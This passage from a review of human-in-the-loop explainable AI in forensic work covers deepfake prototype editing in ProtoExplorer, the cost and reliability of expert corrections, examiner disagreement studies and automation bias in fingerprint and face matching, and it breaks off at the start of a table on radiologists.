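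The program can do this quickly because changing a prototype doesn't change the encoder, which is by far the largest part of the model. The last layer has only 80 weights (40 prototypes times two classes). During the original training, the program saves the outputs of the encoder and the prototype layer for each training video. After a deletion, it reuses the saved similarity scores and retrains only the last layer. Retraining and testing together take less than a second. After a replacement, it also calculates similarity scores for the new prototype, which takes a few seconds.

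To see what retraining the last layer does, suppose two prototypes are nearly identical, so they always get about the same similarity score, and the examiner deletes one of them.

| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Joint contribution when similarity is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deletion | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| B deleted, no retraining | 1.5 | none | 1.2 |
| B deleted, last layer retrained | 2.0 | none | 1.6 |

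When an examiner deletes prototype B, the model responds less strongly to whatever B had in common with prototype A. If the model is then retrained, A can take over B's weight. In that case the model treats every video as it did before, and the deletion has only shortened the examiner's list of prototypes.

A similar problem could arise with replacements. An examiner might add an eyebrow prototype because a court will expect an opinion on the eyebrows, but retraining might give it a weight close to zero. The set of prototypes would then seem to cover the whole face, even though the eyebrows hardly affected the result. ProtoExplorer shows the weight under each prototype, so an examiner who knows what the number means could notice the problem.

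The examiner can also work only with the features the encoder already extracts. If the encoder has learned to respond to traces left by a compressor, deleting one prototype that reflects those traces does not remove them from the other 39 prototypes.

### How five experts used ProtoExplorer

De Leeuw den Bouter's team based the first version on published work, conversations with experts at the institute, and the experience of a team member who testifies in court as an expert witness on deepfakes. Five video experts from the institute then tried it. All had worked there for more than nine years, had detected deepfakes in forensic work, and knew about deep learning. They were therefore better prepared than the firearm examiners whom Krishnan and Hofmann describe. The video experts already used automatic detectors but relied heavily on inspecting videos themselves.

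Each expert had an individual session of 90 to 110 minutes. After an introduction and a demonstration, they spent 30 to 40 minutes on four tasks while thinking aloud. They explored the model, analysed a disputed video without knowing whether it was genuine, deleted or replaced prototypes, and analysed the video again with the changed model. A short interview followed. The researchers transcribed the recordings and sorted the comments by subject.

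The experts used the program fluently. They liked being able to average the scores over a chosen stretch of video, a feature one of them had not seen in other deepfake software. Their main criticism was that the prototypes did not cover the whole face. To defend a conclusion in court, examiners have to show that they looked at every part of the face, including the eyebrows, mouth, teeth and hairline. The model had no prototypes for some of these regions, and the program could not always offer a suitable replacement. Prototypes for the two classes could also show different regions, such as noses for one and chins for the other.

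The matches were also hard to explain, because a prototype did not always match the same part of the face in the disputed video. The researchers suspect this happens partly because the network compares motion as well as appearance, and the experts found the motion hard to grasp even when the program displayed it. The explanation was faithful in that these matches determine the network's score, but it was much less plausible to people who compare the same feature in each video, such as the mouth.

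When the experts changed the model, they agreed most clearly on removing duplicate prototypes. In choosing replacements, some looked for visible signs of manipulation and others for a part of the face missing from the set. They found the suggested replacements hard to interpret and often too similar. One expert replaced three nearly identical prototypes, which made the set more varied and the model slightly more accurate. Alam and Altiparmak describe ProtoExplorer as improving the model with each iteration, but one slight gain is weak evidence for that.

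Experts also had practical complaints. Testing a change took 60 to 120 seconds, and the label "similarity" left some unsure whether a high number was good or bad. One expert proposed starting with no prototypes and adding them one at a time from specific signs of manipulation, which DPNet cannot do because it needs an initial set.

The second version was faster and had clearer maps of the matching regions, a chart of how the prototypes were spread over the face, and a two-dimensional map of the candidates. When the researchers showed it to the experts in interviews, they found most of the changes useful, but they had trouble reading the candidate map and wanted to search for prototypes by facial region. One said that an expert ultimately needs to be able to state which frames are suspicious and where in the frame the manipulation is visible.

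The first version only tested a changed model and did not retrain its last layer. The experts' only reported hands-on sessions were with that version, so the evaluation includes no observations of an examiner using the retraining.

### What the evaluation can show

Sessions like these can reveal problems that accuracy figures don't show. DPNet had outperformed an earlier network whose prototypes were still images, which suggested that adding motion helped. It became clear that the motion was hard to explain only when experts tried to use the prototypes. The evaluation also credibly describes what these five people need to defend a conclusion.

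The paper does not show whether ProtoExplorer helps examiners reach correct conclusions more often. It does not report how many experts judged the disputed video correctly before or after they changed the model. Because they analysed the same video twice, any change of mind could also have come from the second look. Two of the four authors worked at the institute, so some participants may have been judging a colleague's program.

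The ProtoExplorer paper argues that a direct comparison with the institute's existing tools would be difficult, because those tools differ in their training data, their models and the way people use them. This is a fair objection, but examiners could have used ProtoExplorer on videos whose origin the researchers knew, with the original model for half of them and a refined model for the other half. This test would need many videos, because if five examiners each judged one video, all five would be right about one time in twenty even if each examiner were right only 55% of the time.

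Another aim of changing the prototypes, according to the paper, is to make predictions less biased. The training videos represent some races and genders better than others, and the paper notes that studying this problem would first require labeling the videos by race and gender.

### An untested proposal and a drug-testing company

The second human-in-the-loop work in Alam and Altiparmak's table, *Human-in-the-Loop XAI-enabled Vulnerability Detection, Investigation, and Mitigation* (Nguyen and Choo, 2021), is much less developed. It proposes a framework in which a security analyst or forensic investigator works with a model on a software weakness. According to Alam and Altiparmak, the analyst compares pieces of evidence and corrects errors from the previous round. The system then changes the model's input accordingly, and after the last round the analyst writes the report. Nguyen and Choo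 presented the idea in a two-minute talk among the late-breaking results at a software engineering conference. The outline is reasonable, but there is no evidence that an investigator could work with the system or that its explanations would improve.

Another way to use an expert's knowledge is to write it down as rules. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Digital Forensics* (Kelly, Sachan and colleagues, 2020) describes a company that tests hair and nails for drugs. Its experts decide how likely it is that a client used a drug or was merely exposed to it. They combine laboratory results with a questionnaire about the client's medical history, drug use and hair care, which matters because some chemical treatments can hide a drug. The company has no fixed levels that separate use from exposure, so experts can reach different conclusions.

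Kelly and colleagues drew a simplified decision tree for one anonymised drug. If the client admits using it in the past 12 months, the expert records use. Otherwise the expert looks for the first of three metabolites, substances the body makes from the drug. If that metabolite is present, its levels in different sections of the hair help the expert distinguish use from exposure. If it is absent but the second metabolite is present, the expert concludes that the client was exposed. If both are absent, the expert checks for the third.

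The published text gives two opposite outcomes for detecting the third metabolite, presumably because a "not" is missing from one of them. Anyone who can read the tree can spot such a mistake and correct it, which nobody could do with an error in DPNet's encoder. But a tree this small leaves out most of what makes the cases hard, including the levels on which the experts disagree.

The company mainly wanted to automate decisions and reports so that its experts had time for research and unusual cases. Kelly and colleagues suggested that experts could update the rules as the chemistry advances, and that trees learned from case data could expose hidden biases in the hand-drawn ones. They also suggested that an examiner working interactively with a model could stop collecting expensive evidence once there was enough. They did not build or test any of these systems, and in 2020 they noted that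 nobody had yet explored explainable interactive learning in forensic science.

### Identifying the camera behind a video

The experts who used ProtoExplorer knew what a face should look like. An examiner trying to identify which camera recorded a video has less to go on, because the answer depends on faint traces the camera leaves in the picture. Veksler, Akkaya and Uluagac (2026), in *Digital Forensic AI You Can Explain*, studied two leading models for this task. They checked whether the models' explanations consistently pointed to the same areas of the picture and whether the explanations depended on what the video showed.

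Both models identified cameras accurately, but the areas that mattered most to their decisions were not stable, and the content of the video affected the explanations. This should worry an examiner, because a model that responds to the scene may have learned where a camera's owner often films. The method lets examiners check for this dependence and judge whether an explanation is reliable enough to use.

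Correcting the models would be harder. If the highlighted area keeps moving, an examiner cannot mark one area as irrelevant and expect the correction to apply to the next video. *Don't Guess, Escalate* (2025), a paper on AI systems for multimedia forensics, notes that existing explanation methods are hard to apply to evidence such as inconsistent noise or compression traces. In such cases, an examiner could detect a suspicious explanation without being able to describe the right one.

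### Recent tests with investigators and other users

The people who tested some newer forensic systems were not necessarily examiners. For *ForenX* (2025), a system that explains in words why an image looks AI-generated, 20 users rated the explanations of 100 images for qualities such as accuracy and completeness. They preferred ForenX to a competing model, but the paper does not describe them as forensic specialists. *FORGE* (2025) asked its raters to imagine they were investigators and score how useful an explanation would be as a starting point. Such ratings can show that an explanation is specific and easy to follow, but they are little help in judging whether it would withstand questioning by a defence lawyer, which few of the raters are likely to have faced.

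Other developers have tested their systems on real casework. *CHARLIE* (Carneiro, Meirelles and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model system at the forensic institute of the civil police in Brazil's Federal District. The system extracts details such as the location and type of collision from about 2,000 traffic accident reports a year, and links each detail to its source document so that analysts can check it. The institute has used it for four consecutive annual reports, which shows that it is useful enough to keep running. However, the evaluation consists of case studies and includes no experiment on how well analysts catch the system's errors.

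*Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar move from the laboratory to real evidence, which exposed a classifier failure that none of the benchmark datasets had revealed. The system's developers leave evaluation by legal practitioners to future work.

The most informative recent test took place at the UK's National Crime Agency. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines a tool that searches a database of serious sexual offences for crimes by the same offender. Its users are crime analysts who compare offenders' behaviour, rather than examiners of physical or digital evidence. For a given crime, the tool ranks others by the probability of a link and shows how much each of five features, including distance, time of day and similarity of behaviour, contributed. Analysts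 can also open a table of behaviours that does not depend on the AI's predictions.

Six analysts worked with real cases in 16 sessions while the researchers observed them and tracked their eye movements and mouse clicks. The analysts looked at all the features in the explanation, used the predictions selectively, and often checked them against the table of behaviours. They found the tool easy to use but had mixed views on how useful it was. The recordings are stronger evidence of how they used the tool than interviews alone, since people can misremember what they did. But all the analysts worked through the cases in the same order, so changes in how they used the tool could reflect either growing familiarity with it or differences between the cases.

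The analysts could inspect the model's reasons but not correct them. In earlier focus groups, analysts had asked to remain the final decision-makers, and the tool leaves the decision with them. Woodhams and colleagues studied the analysts' experience, attention and working methods, so their study does not show how often the analysts found the right links. Every list of 20 crimes contained at least one real link, although neither the analysts nor the researchers who ran the sessions were told this. The study therefore did not test what analysts do when the tool misses every link.

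## How much expert time the loop needs, and how far experts agree

The five video experts who tried ProtoExplorer each had one session, for a total of about eight hours of expert time. A laboratory that ran a correction loop would need its examiners' time repeatedly, leaving them less time for casework. It would also need to know how often its examiners are right, because the model would be trained on their mistaken corrections as well as their correct ones.

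### The perfect expert of active learning

Researchers in active learning call whoever answers the system's questions an oracle. *Proactive learning* (Donmez and Carbonell, 2008) lists four assumptions that the field usually makes about the oracle: it is infallible (never wrong), indefatigable (always answers), individual (the only one) and insensitive to costs (works for free or always charges the same).

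Forensic examiners take longer to judge a blurred clip than a sharp one, and a senior examiner's hour costs more than a trainee's. Examiners also get tired, and they sometimes decline to give an opinion, which can be the correct response in forensic work.

Proactive learning drops all four assumptions. Ordinary active learning only chooses which case to ask about, while proactive learning chooses both the case and the expert, within a fixed budget. To see why the choice of expert matters, suppose, as a simplified example, that a right correction improves the model by 1 point and a wrong one worsens it by 2. A trainee's correction uses 1 unit of the budget and a senior examiner's uses 3.

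| Who corrects what | Chance of being right | Expected points | Points per unit of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee, easy clip | 95% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Senior examiner, easy clip | 99% | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| Trainee, hard clip | 65% | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Senior examiner, hard clip | 90% | 0.70 | 0.23 |

The trainee should get the easy clips, even though the senior examiner is slightly better at them. The trainee's corrections on hard clips would, on average, make the model worse, so the laboratory should send those clips to the senior examiner or leave them uncorrected.

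This calculation requires knowing how often each person is right, which laboratories rarely know. *Efficiently Learning the Accuracy of Labeling Sources for Selective Sampling*, a follow-up by Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, estimates each person's accuracy during labelling. Zilberstein, in *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning* (2016), describes a system that also continually estimates whether the labels it already has are correct, and weighs the value of correct labels against the cost of asking.

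These methods suit a project with many people to choose from. Donmez and colleagues had in mind online marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where anyone can hire labellers cheaply, but a forensic laboratory may have only three people who can judge a deepfake. If nobody knows the right answers, a program can only check an expert against the other experts, so it will count a mistake they all make as correct.

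### A time budget

A rough budget for one round of corrections is

hours = cases × minutes per correction × examiners per case / 60

If 2 examiners each spend 3 minutes correcting each of 1,000 cases, one round takes 100 hours of examiner time. All three inputs are assumed, and each could be far off.

The loop might need far fewer cases. Ross and colleagues changed what their network relied on with as few as 50 masked pictures, and at the same rate two examiners would mark 50 clips in 5 hours. But the examiners first have to find the explanations that need correcting. If one heat map in ten is wrong and each takes a minute to read, they must read 500 to find 50. That adds about 17 hours for two examiners, more than three times as long as the marking.

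Three minutes may be too few for an examiner to watch the clip, read the heat map and mark the irrelevant region. If a defence lawyer might later ask why the examiner ruled out that region, the examiner also has to write down a reason. In the first version of ProtoExplorer, just testing a change took one to two minutes.

Retraining takes more expert time, because a corrected model can start relying on another confounder and someone has to read its new heat maps. New kinds of forgery also add to the work. Alam and Altiparmak list out-of-date training data among the sources of bias in forensic AI, and corrections made for last year's face swaps are out-of-date data too. A second opinion doubles the hours, and when the two examiners disagree, the laboratory needs a third examiner. The table adds these sources of extra work one at a time, assuming that two examiners disagree on a fifth of the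 cases.

| What the laboratory does | Hours per year |
|---|---|
| One examiner, one round | 50 |
| Two examiners per case | 100 |
| A third examiner where the two disagree | 110 |
| Four such rounds a year | 440 |
| Ten minutes per correction instead of three | 1,467 |

If a full-time examiner works 1,600 hours a year, the last line amounts to about nine tenths of one examiner's year for a single detector. The first line amounts to little more than a week. A laboratory could roughly estimate its own workload by timing two examiners on a few dozen clips and counting their disagreements.

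### Examiners already have a queue

Few police forces have much time to spare. In 2022, HMICFRS, which inspects the police in England and Wales, found more than 25,000 devices waiting for examination (*An inspection into how well the police and other agencies use digital forensics in their investigations*), and that count probably left some out. More recently, Computer Weekly reported that a House of Lords committee had put the backlog at over 20,000 devices and warned that it had not shrunk in years. The queue is long on either count, but the two figures do not fit together well. Either the backlog did fall after 2022 or the counts cover different devices.

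Devon & Cornwall Police (2025) reported 415 outstanding digital forensics cases on 5 September 2025. Of these, 206 were at least four months old, including 44 that were more than a year old. The force aims to start even its lowest-priority cases within three months. Some of the outstanding cases may already have been under way, so it did not necessarily miss this target for all 206 older cases.

Device backlogs vary widely between forces. Computer Weekly learned through freedom-of-information requests that Greater Manchester Police had 1,349 devices waiting. The Police Service of Northern Ireland had 112 that had waited for over a year, including eight that had waited for more than two. The City of London Police had 76, none of which had waited longer than a month. A hundred hours of corrections would be a modest request in the City of London, but in Northern Ireland it would further delay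 cases that had already waited more than a year.

The UK's National Audit Office found critical skills shortages in its 2025 report on police productivity, according to Digital Forensics Magazine's *Digital Forensics in UK Law Enforcement*. A backlog alone does not prove a shortage of examiners, since locked phones and slow equipment also delay cases.

The Arkansas state crime laboratory describes an examiner it added in July 2024 as critical to shortening its waits for phone examinations, though it also credits changes in workflow. *Arkansas Crime Lab Eliminates Digital Evidence Backlog* (2026), a state announcement republished by Forensic Magazine, reports that the average wait fell from 667 days in 2023 to about 70 in 2026. By June 2026 every phone had an examiner and none of the cases dated from before March, but the laboratory still has a backlog of computers.

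That improvement took time, and the average wait was still 479 days in 2025, after the new examiner had joined. Training may account for part of the delay, and old cases for another part, since their long waits count toward the average when the laboratory finishes them. A demanding correction loop, like the one in the last line of the table above, would use nearly all the working hours that Arkansas gained by adding this one examiner.

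### Knowing about models as well as evidence

The loop also needs people who know some machine learning. Alam and Altiparmak, citing three earlier works, say that most practitioners in cyber forensics have limited knowledge of AI. They add that retraining a model is an advanced skill because someone has to choose the settings that govern how it learns. A police force could teach its examiners to do this, but Alam and Altiparmak would rather developers built tools that do it automatically.

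Tools would greatly reduce the training needed, but people would still have to use their judgement, for example to find test clips from another source and to remember that a heat map that looks sensible may not show what the model actually relied on.

Alam and Altiparmak also recommend workshops for forensic practitioners and AI researchers, and a shared vocabulary, because they see the lack of contact between the two communities as a major obstacle. They add that nobody has yet done concrete work to bring the two together.

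### How a fraud-detection team chose its teachers

Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) had to find both expert teachers and a large number of labels for *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*. Their system, JOEL, helps fraud analysts review online payments. Like the concept model for knee x-rays, it bases its answer on named concepts, such as "suspicious email" or "good customer history". JOEL shows the analyst these concepts as its explanation. The analyst then makes a decision and ticks the concepts used to reach it, and JOEL adjusts its weights to fit those answers.

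The team had 9.3 million payments, far too many for people to label with concepts. But the retailer already used hand-written rules to flag odd payments, so the team made 300 links between rules and concepts with the help of fraud specialists. For example, a rule that fires when a customer has tried several cards in a week adds the labels "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". A program could then label every payment without further work by an expert.

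Three in-house analysts then labelled 1,561 payments by hand. Before letting them change the model, the team tested their accuracy without showing them any explanations and required a score of at least 0.5. All three passed, with scores of 0.636, 0.612 and 0.597. If half the test payments were fraudulent, guessing would give a score of about 0.5, so the minimum was low for people who would be teaching the model.

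The team used 800 of the hand-labelled payments to teach the network and 561 for the final test. They made the network learn 500 times faster than before, so that a few hundred answers could shift a model trained on millions of payments. The table shows some of the results as AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a payment with the concept above one without it, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Concept | Tested on labels from rules | Tested on analysts' labels, before teaching | Tested on analysts' labels, after teaching |
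|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious items | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Suspicious IP address | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Suspicious delivery | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| High-speed ordering | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Suspicious customer | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Good customer history | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Mean of all 12 concepts | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Before teaching, the model reproduced the rules' labels well but predicted the analysts' labels little better than chance. The payments the analysts reviewed may have been harder cases, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the same terms had different meanings in the rules and in the analysts' labels. Balayan and colleagues are therefore too generous in concluding that the model's explanations generalise from the rules. The rules were also written mainly to catch suspicious behaviour, so they gave the model few examples of legitimate customers.

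Teaching raised the mean by 0.07, which the team reports as an improvement of about 13.57%. Eight concepts improved and four got worse. The team suspects that the analysts understood some concepts differently, and suggests keeping only the answers on which several analysts agree. That would multiply the expert time needed. At 3 minutes per payment, one analyst would need 78 hours to label all 1,561 payments, and three analysts each labelling every payment would need 234 hours in total.

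The test is also weak because the three analysts supplied the labels for both the teaching and the final test. A higher score therefore means that the model's concepts came closer to the analysts' own. This doesn't necessarily make the model more accurate, because the analysts are right only about six times in ten.

A forensic laboratory could try the same shortcut by turning its existing checks, such as one for inconsistent file dates, into provisional labels. This would spare its examiners the routine labelling. But such checks only cover what examiners already knew to look for, and the website logo became a problem because nobody had thought of it.

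### The same evidence, different findings

Fraud analysts have to guess a customer's intentions, so disagreement among them may be unsurprising. Digital forensics has a reputation for being more exact. OJJDP's *Evaluating Digital Forensic Expert Witnesses*, a US Justice Department guide for attorneys, calls repeatability the hallmark of the field, meaning that a second examiner who repeats the work will get the same results.

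Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror tested this in 2021. Bastian, in *New Study Reveals Digital Forensic Examiners Inclined to Biasability*, reports that 53 examiners from eight countries worked alone on the same evidence file, representing an ordinary workplace computer. All read the same scenario about a leak of confidential information. A control group received nothing else, while the others also received information suggesting strong guilt, weak guilt or innocence. The file was 3 gigabytes and the examiners had four to five hours, according to The Justice Gap's *Digital forensic evidence relied upon in court is prone to 'bias and error'*.

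Sunde and Dror selected 11 traces in the file that an examiner with basic skills could find. None of the examiners found all 11, and only 8% of them, about four people, found eight to ten. Examiners who had read that the suspect was probably innocent found the fewest traces, and those who had read weak evidence of guilt found the most.

The examiners also agreed poorly on which traces were present, what each trace meant and what to conclude. Simply Forensic's *A study shows Digital forensics experts prone to bias* reports agreement scores below a common minimum of 0.667, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

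The size of the context effect is uncertain because the groups averaged only 13 people. Oddly, weak evidence of guilt led to more findings than strong evidence did. Perhaps examiners who thought the case was already strong stopped looking sooner, but the experiment cannot show whether they did. The low agreement among examiners is better supported, because it draws on all 53 of them and on traces that should have been easy to find.

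These examiners were searching disks, not correcting a model. Reading a heat map is a different task, but it also depends on noticing what is there. An examiner who overlooks part of a logo produces an incomplete mask, which weakens the correction.

Sunde and Dror's framework also distinguishes disagreement between experts from inconsistency in one expert who sees the same evidence at different times. Their experiment compared different examiners, so it does not show how consistent each one is. Consistency matters in a loop with several rounds a year, because an examiner who marks the jaw as irrelevant in March and as important in June gives the model contradictory feedback. A laboratory could check for this by including some old clips in each new round without telling the examiners.

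### Tests of skill and of real reports

A year later, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a larger but looser test in *Results from a Black-Box Study for Digital Forensic Examiners* (Guttman, Laamanen and colleagues, 2022). The test was open to anyone who said digital forensics was part of their job, and it offered two mock cases, one on a phone and one on a hard drive. Each case had 24 multiple-choice questions, ranging from who the phone's user had contacted to how someone had used Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity.

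Only 77 of the 394 people who signed up for the phone case completed it, and only 102 of 450 completed the hard-drive case, according to Forensic Resources' *Results from a Black Box Study for Digital Forensic Examiners*, an article for defence lawyers. Forensic Resources also notes that the number of correct answers varied a lot, and that the only characteristic associated with higher scores was completing a certification programme.

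The evidence for choosing a laboratory's teachers by certificate is thin. Guttman and colleagues consider their samples too small for meaningful conclusions about what makes an individual examiner effective, and they did not set out to measure an error rate. Participants could also skip questions, so a low score may reflect a lack of time rather than a lack of skill. Guttman and colleagues do conclude that examiners could answer difficult questions.

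The two studies can be reconciled because their tasks differed. With a multiple-choice question, the examiner knows what to look for, whereas Sunde and Dror's participants had to notice the traces unprompted. An examiner may be good at interpreting a trace once it has been pointed out and still overlook it in a large file. Like a multiple-choice question, a heat map directs the examiner's attention, which may help with a brightly highlighted logo but not with a confounder that the heat map leaves dark.

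Stoykova, Andersen and Franke (2022) assessed 124 forensic reports from real casework, covering 187 computers, phones and storage devices, and judged how reliable the methods were at each stage of the work. Auditing real cases avoids the artificial conditions of a mock case. But an audit can measure agreement only if two examiners have reported on the same device, which backlogs make less likely.

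### What a second opinion can fix

When examiners disagree, asking more of them and combining their answers reduces random error, because individual mistakes partly cancel out. A bias that pushes all the examiners in the same direction remains.

Suppose several examiners rate, from 0 to 100, how relevant a highlighted patch is to whether a face is genuine, and the laboratory averages their ratings. If their individual errors are independent of each other, then

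(typical error)² = (shared bias)² + (individual spread)² / number of examiners

The individual spread is the typical size of one examiner's own error. The table uses an assumed spread of 20 points and an assumed shared bias of 10 points, with the earlier time budget of 1,000 cases at 3 minutes each.

| Examiners per case | Typical error of the average | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 points | 50 |
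| 2 | 17.3 points | 100 |
| 4 | 14.1 points | 200 |
| 16 | 11.2 points | 800 |

Adding a second examiner takes 50 more hours and reduces the typical error by about 5 points. Going from 4 examiners to 16 takes another 600 hours and reduces it by 3 points. The typical error never falls below 10 points, however many examiners the laboratory adds, because they all share a 10-point bias.

The same is largely true of yes-or-no answers. If JOEL's three analysts made their mistakes independently, a majority vote among them would be right 67% of the time, compared with an average of 61.5% for one analyst. That is a small gain for three times the work, and it would be even smaller if they all misjudged the same payments.

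When people tend to overlook evidence, combining what each examiner finds makes more sense than taking a vote. If two examiners each have an independent 60% chance of noticing a trace, there is an 84% chance that at least one will. Applied to heat maps, this would mean masking every region that any examiner marks. But then one examiner's mistake is enough to mask real evidence, which was the most damaging kind of error in the earlier worked example. Masking only the regions that all examiners mark avoids this, but may leave part of the logo unmasked.

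Experts can disagree without any of them being wrong. Those at the drug-testing company, for example, have no fixed levels to go by, and averaging their answers would produce a level that none of them had proposed or could defend. The company would first have to decide on a standard, and training a model on the average would only hide the lack of one.

Shared bias is also hard to detect. Sunde and Dror could see the effect of case information because they gave different groups different information. In an ordinary laboratory, two examiners on the same case may both know that the suspect has confessed. They might then agree because of what they were told, and their supervisor would have no way to tell whether they agreed for that reason or because they were both right. Sunde and Dror warn, in a passage Bastian quotes, that consistency "does not imply accuracy or validity".

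Simply Forensic reports a recommendation to give examiners only the information their task requires, and to test them with fake cases they believe are real. Deciding what an examiner needs to know can be difficult in casework. It is easier in a correction loop, because someone marking a logo on a training clip doesn't need to know anything about a suspect. The second examiner can also work without seeing the first one's marks.

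A laboratory could also add 50 fake cases to the loop, using clips in which it had planted logos or other confounders, and count how many its examiners mark correctly. With two examiners each spending 3 minutes per clip, this would take 5 hours of examiner time per round. It would give the laboratory the accuracy figures that proactive learning needs and reveal mistakes that all the examiners share. Withholding the case file would still leave one source of shared bias, the heat map that every examiner has to look at.

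## How the machine's output changes the expert's judgement

The system has already shaped the task before an examiner reads a heat map. It may have chosen the clip, put it near the top of a list and given it a score. The heat map then serves as a reason for that score. If the examiner's answer becomes training data, any effect of these earlier steps on that answer carries over into the next version of the model.

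A system's output can lead an expert into two opposite mistakes. Overreliance is accepting the output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Steps to reduce one can easily increase the other, so an experiment that reports only one is hard to interpret.

### Which cases reach the expert

Face recognition programs score the similarity of two photographs and report a match if the score exceeds a threshold. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches, but the remaining ones involve people who look very much alike.

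Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured how well people catch false matches made by software. They took four commercial programs and set each one's threshold so that it would wrongly match one pair of different people in 1,000, then one in 10,000, 100,000 and a million. Among the pairs of different people whose scores fell between these thresholds, they picked those that each program scored as most alike. Each of 801 untrained volunteers then judged 12 pairs, nine of which showed different people. The volunteers caught some of the false matches, but fewer at the stricter settings, and their success also depended on which program supplied the pairs.

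The volunteers never saw a program's decision, so selection alone made their task harder. An agency that tightens its threshold will have fewer errors to catch, but its reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of them, so their past record is a poor guide to how they will do at the new threshold.

Large fingerprint databases have a similar effect. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) cites the Madrid bombing case, in which a suspect was falsely identified and the two prints were remarkably similar. A search through tens of millions of prints can find such a look-alike, but an examiner comparing only a few suspects' prints would be very unlikely to see one. Dror and Wertheim found no guidelines, from professional bodies or from dozens of laboratories, on whether examiners should require a closer resemblance when a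 print comes from such a search.

A laboratory could check examiners under these conditions by deliberately adding wrong answers. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, suggest including similar-looking people who cannot have committed the crime, for example because they had already died. They did not test the idea. Anyone who picks one of these faces has made a mistake, so the laboratory could count errors in real casework. The extra time would depend on how many faces it adds.

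### Where a candidate stands in the list

An automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) compares a mark from a crime scene with stored prints and returns a list of candidates, most similar first. Dror and Wertheim tested whether this order affects the examiner's judgement. A journal version of their main experiment appeared in 2012.

The experiment used 160 marks of medium or low quality, each with a list of 10 or 20 candidates. Each list had five versions, with the true match first, near the top, near the bottom, last or absent. The 23 participants were working examiners qualified to testify in court. They received the lists as part of their ordinary work and did not know about the experiment. They had to compare every candidate on a list, even after finding a match, so each examiner made 2,400 comparisons, for a total of 55,200.

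The examiners missed the true match in 502 of 1,832 comparisons (27.4%), either by excluding it or by calling it inconclusive.

| Position of the true match | Missed |
|---|---|
| First | 26.2% |
| Near the top | 28.3% |
| Near the bottom | 31.3% |
| Last | 26.3% |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. However, examiners spent significantly longer on the matching print when it came first than when the same print came lower down. They also made more errors in quick comparisons, especially when the match was not in first place. If the times in the published statistical model are in seconds, as their size suggests, an examiner who spent ten seconds on the match would miss it about 48% of the time when it was in first place and 65% when it was elsewhere. The difference disappears at a little over two minutes. Dror and Wertheim caution that this link between time and errors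 is a correlation.

The examiners also made 49 false identifications, mostly of candidates in the first two places. In 37 of these cases they had declared more than one match on the same list, which suggests that they clicked the wrong button. The other 12 were also concentrated near the top. Dror and Wertheim attribute this to the candidates' position, because some false identifications occurred on lists that contained the true match further down, and an examiner guided by similarity alone should have chosen that match. This argument is not conclusive, because the program also rated the candidates near the top most similar, and examiners who miss a quarter of true matches could mistake a similar candidate for a true match regardless of its position.

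In the same report's second experiment, the researchers shuffled some of the lists, and false identifications were again concentrated near the top. In the third, position had no overall effect on missed matches or on time, and examiners spent longer on candidates with higher scores. The finding that examiners spend less time on candidates lower in the list is therefore based mainly on the first experiment, and the report's conclusion that ranks matter more than scores is also less well supported than it sounds.

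Shuffling the candidates is an obvious and technically easy remedy, but Dror and Wertheim do not recommend it until someone has checked whether the ranking helps examiners more than it misleads them. In the second experiment, examiners missed more true matches on shuffled lists than on ordinary ones, though this was not a fair test because the scores stayed visible and shuffling often gave the true match a low one. In the third experiment, shuffling made no difference.

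Shuffling the candidates should take no extra time where examiners must compare all of them. But some jurisdictions let examiners stop at the first match, and shuffling could make their work take much longer. The program usually puts a true match first, while in a shuffled list of 20 an examiner would reach it after an average of 10.5 comparisons.

### Scores and verdicts

Stewart and Kukucka showed 149 members of the public a photograph of a robber and three candidates who merely looked similar. Each candidate had a randomly assigned "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the resemblance at 4.21 for the candidate with the highest score, 3.58 for the middle one and 3.20 for the lowest. Yet the scores did not affect whom they accused. Of the 110 participants who picked someone, about a third chose each candidate.

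A second task used different faces and gave a fact about each candidate's past instead of a score. The candidate with previous convictions for similar crimes received 51.2% of the accusations, about twice as many as either of the others. This might mean that biographical facts influence people more than scores do, but the faces in the two tasks also differed in race, so the comparison is uncertain.

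A program that gives a verdict has a clearer effect on decisions. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, ran three experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. In the first, 94 participants recruited through universities judged 192 pairs, and the program was right about 93% of the time. Participants did better with its help, but often failed to reject its wrong verdicts. In a later experiment, adding a similarity rating to the verdict made people more certain of their decisions but did not help them reject wrong verdicts.

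Asking people to disregard the program's verdict is unlikely to solve this. In an earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, described by Kokje and colleagues, participants who were told to ignore the program still did better when it was right than when it was wrong. The influence also seems to grow when the evidence is poor. According to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, people rate two faces as more alike after a program has declared a match, and the effect is stronger if a mask covers the lower half of the face. People also rely more on automation when they are short of time, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*.

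Most of these participants were not experts, and the clearest results for experts come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

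| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
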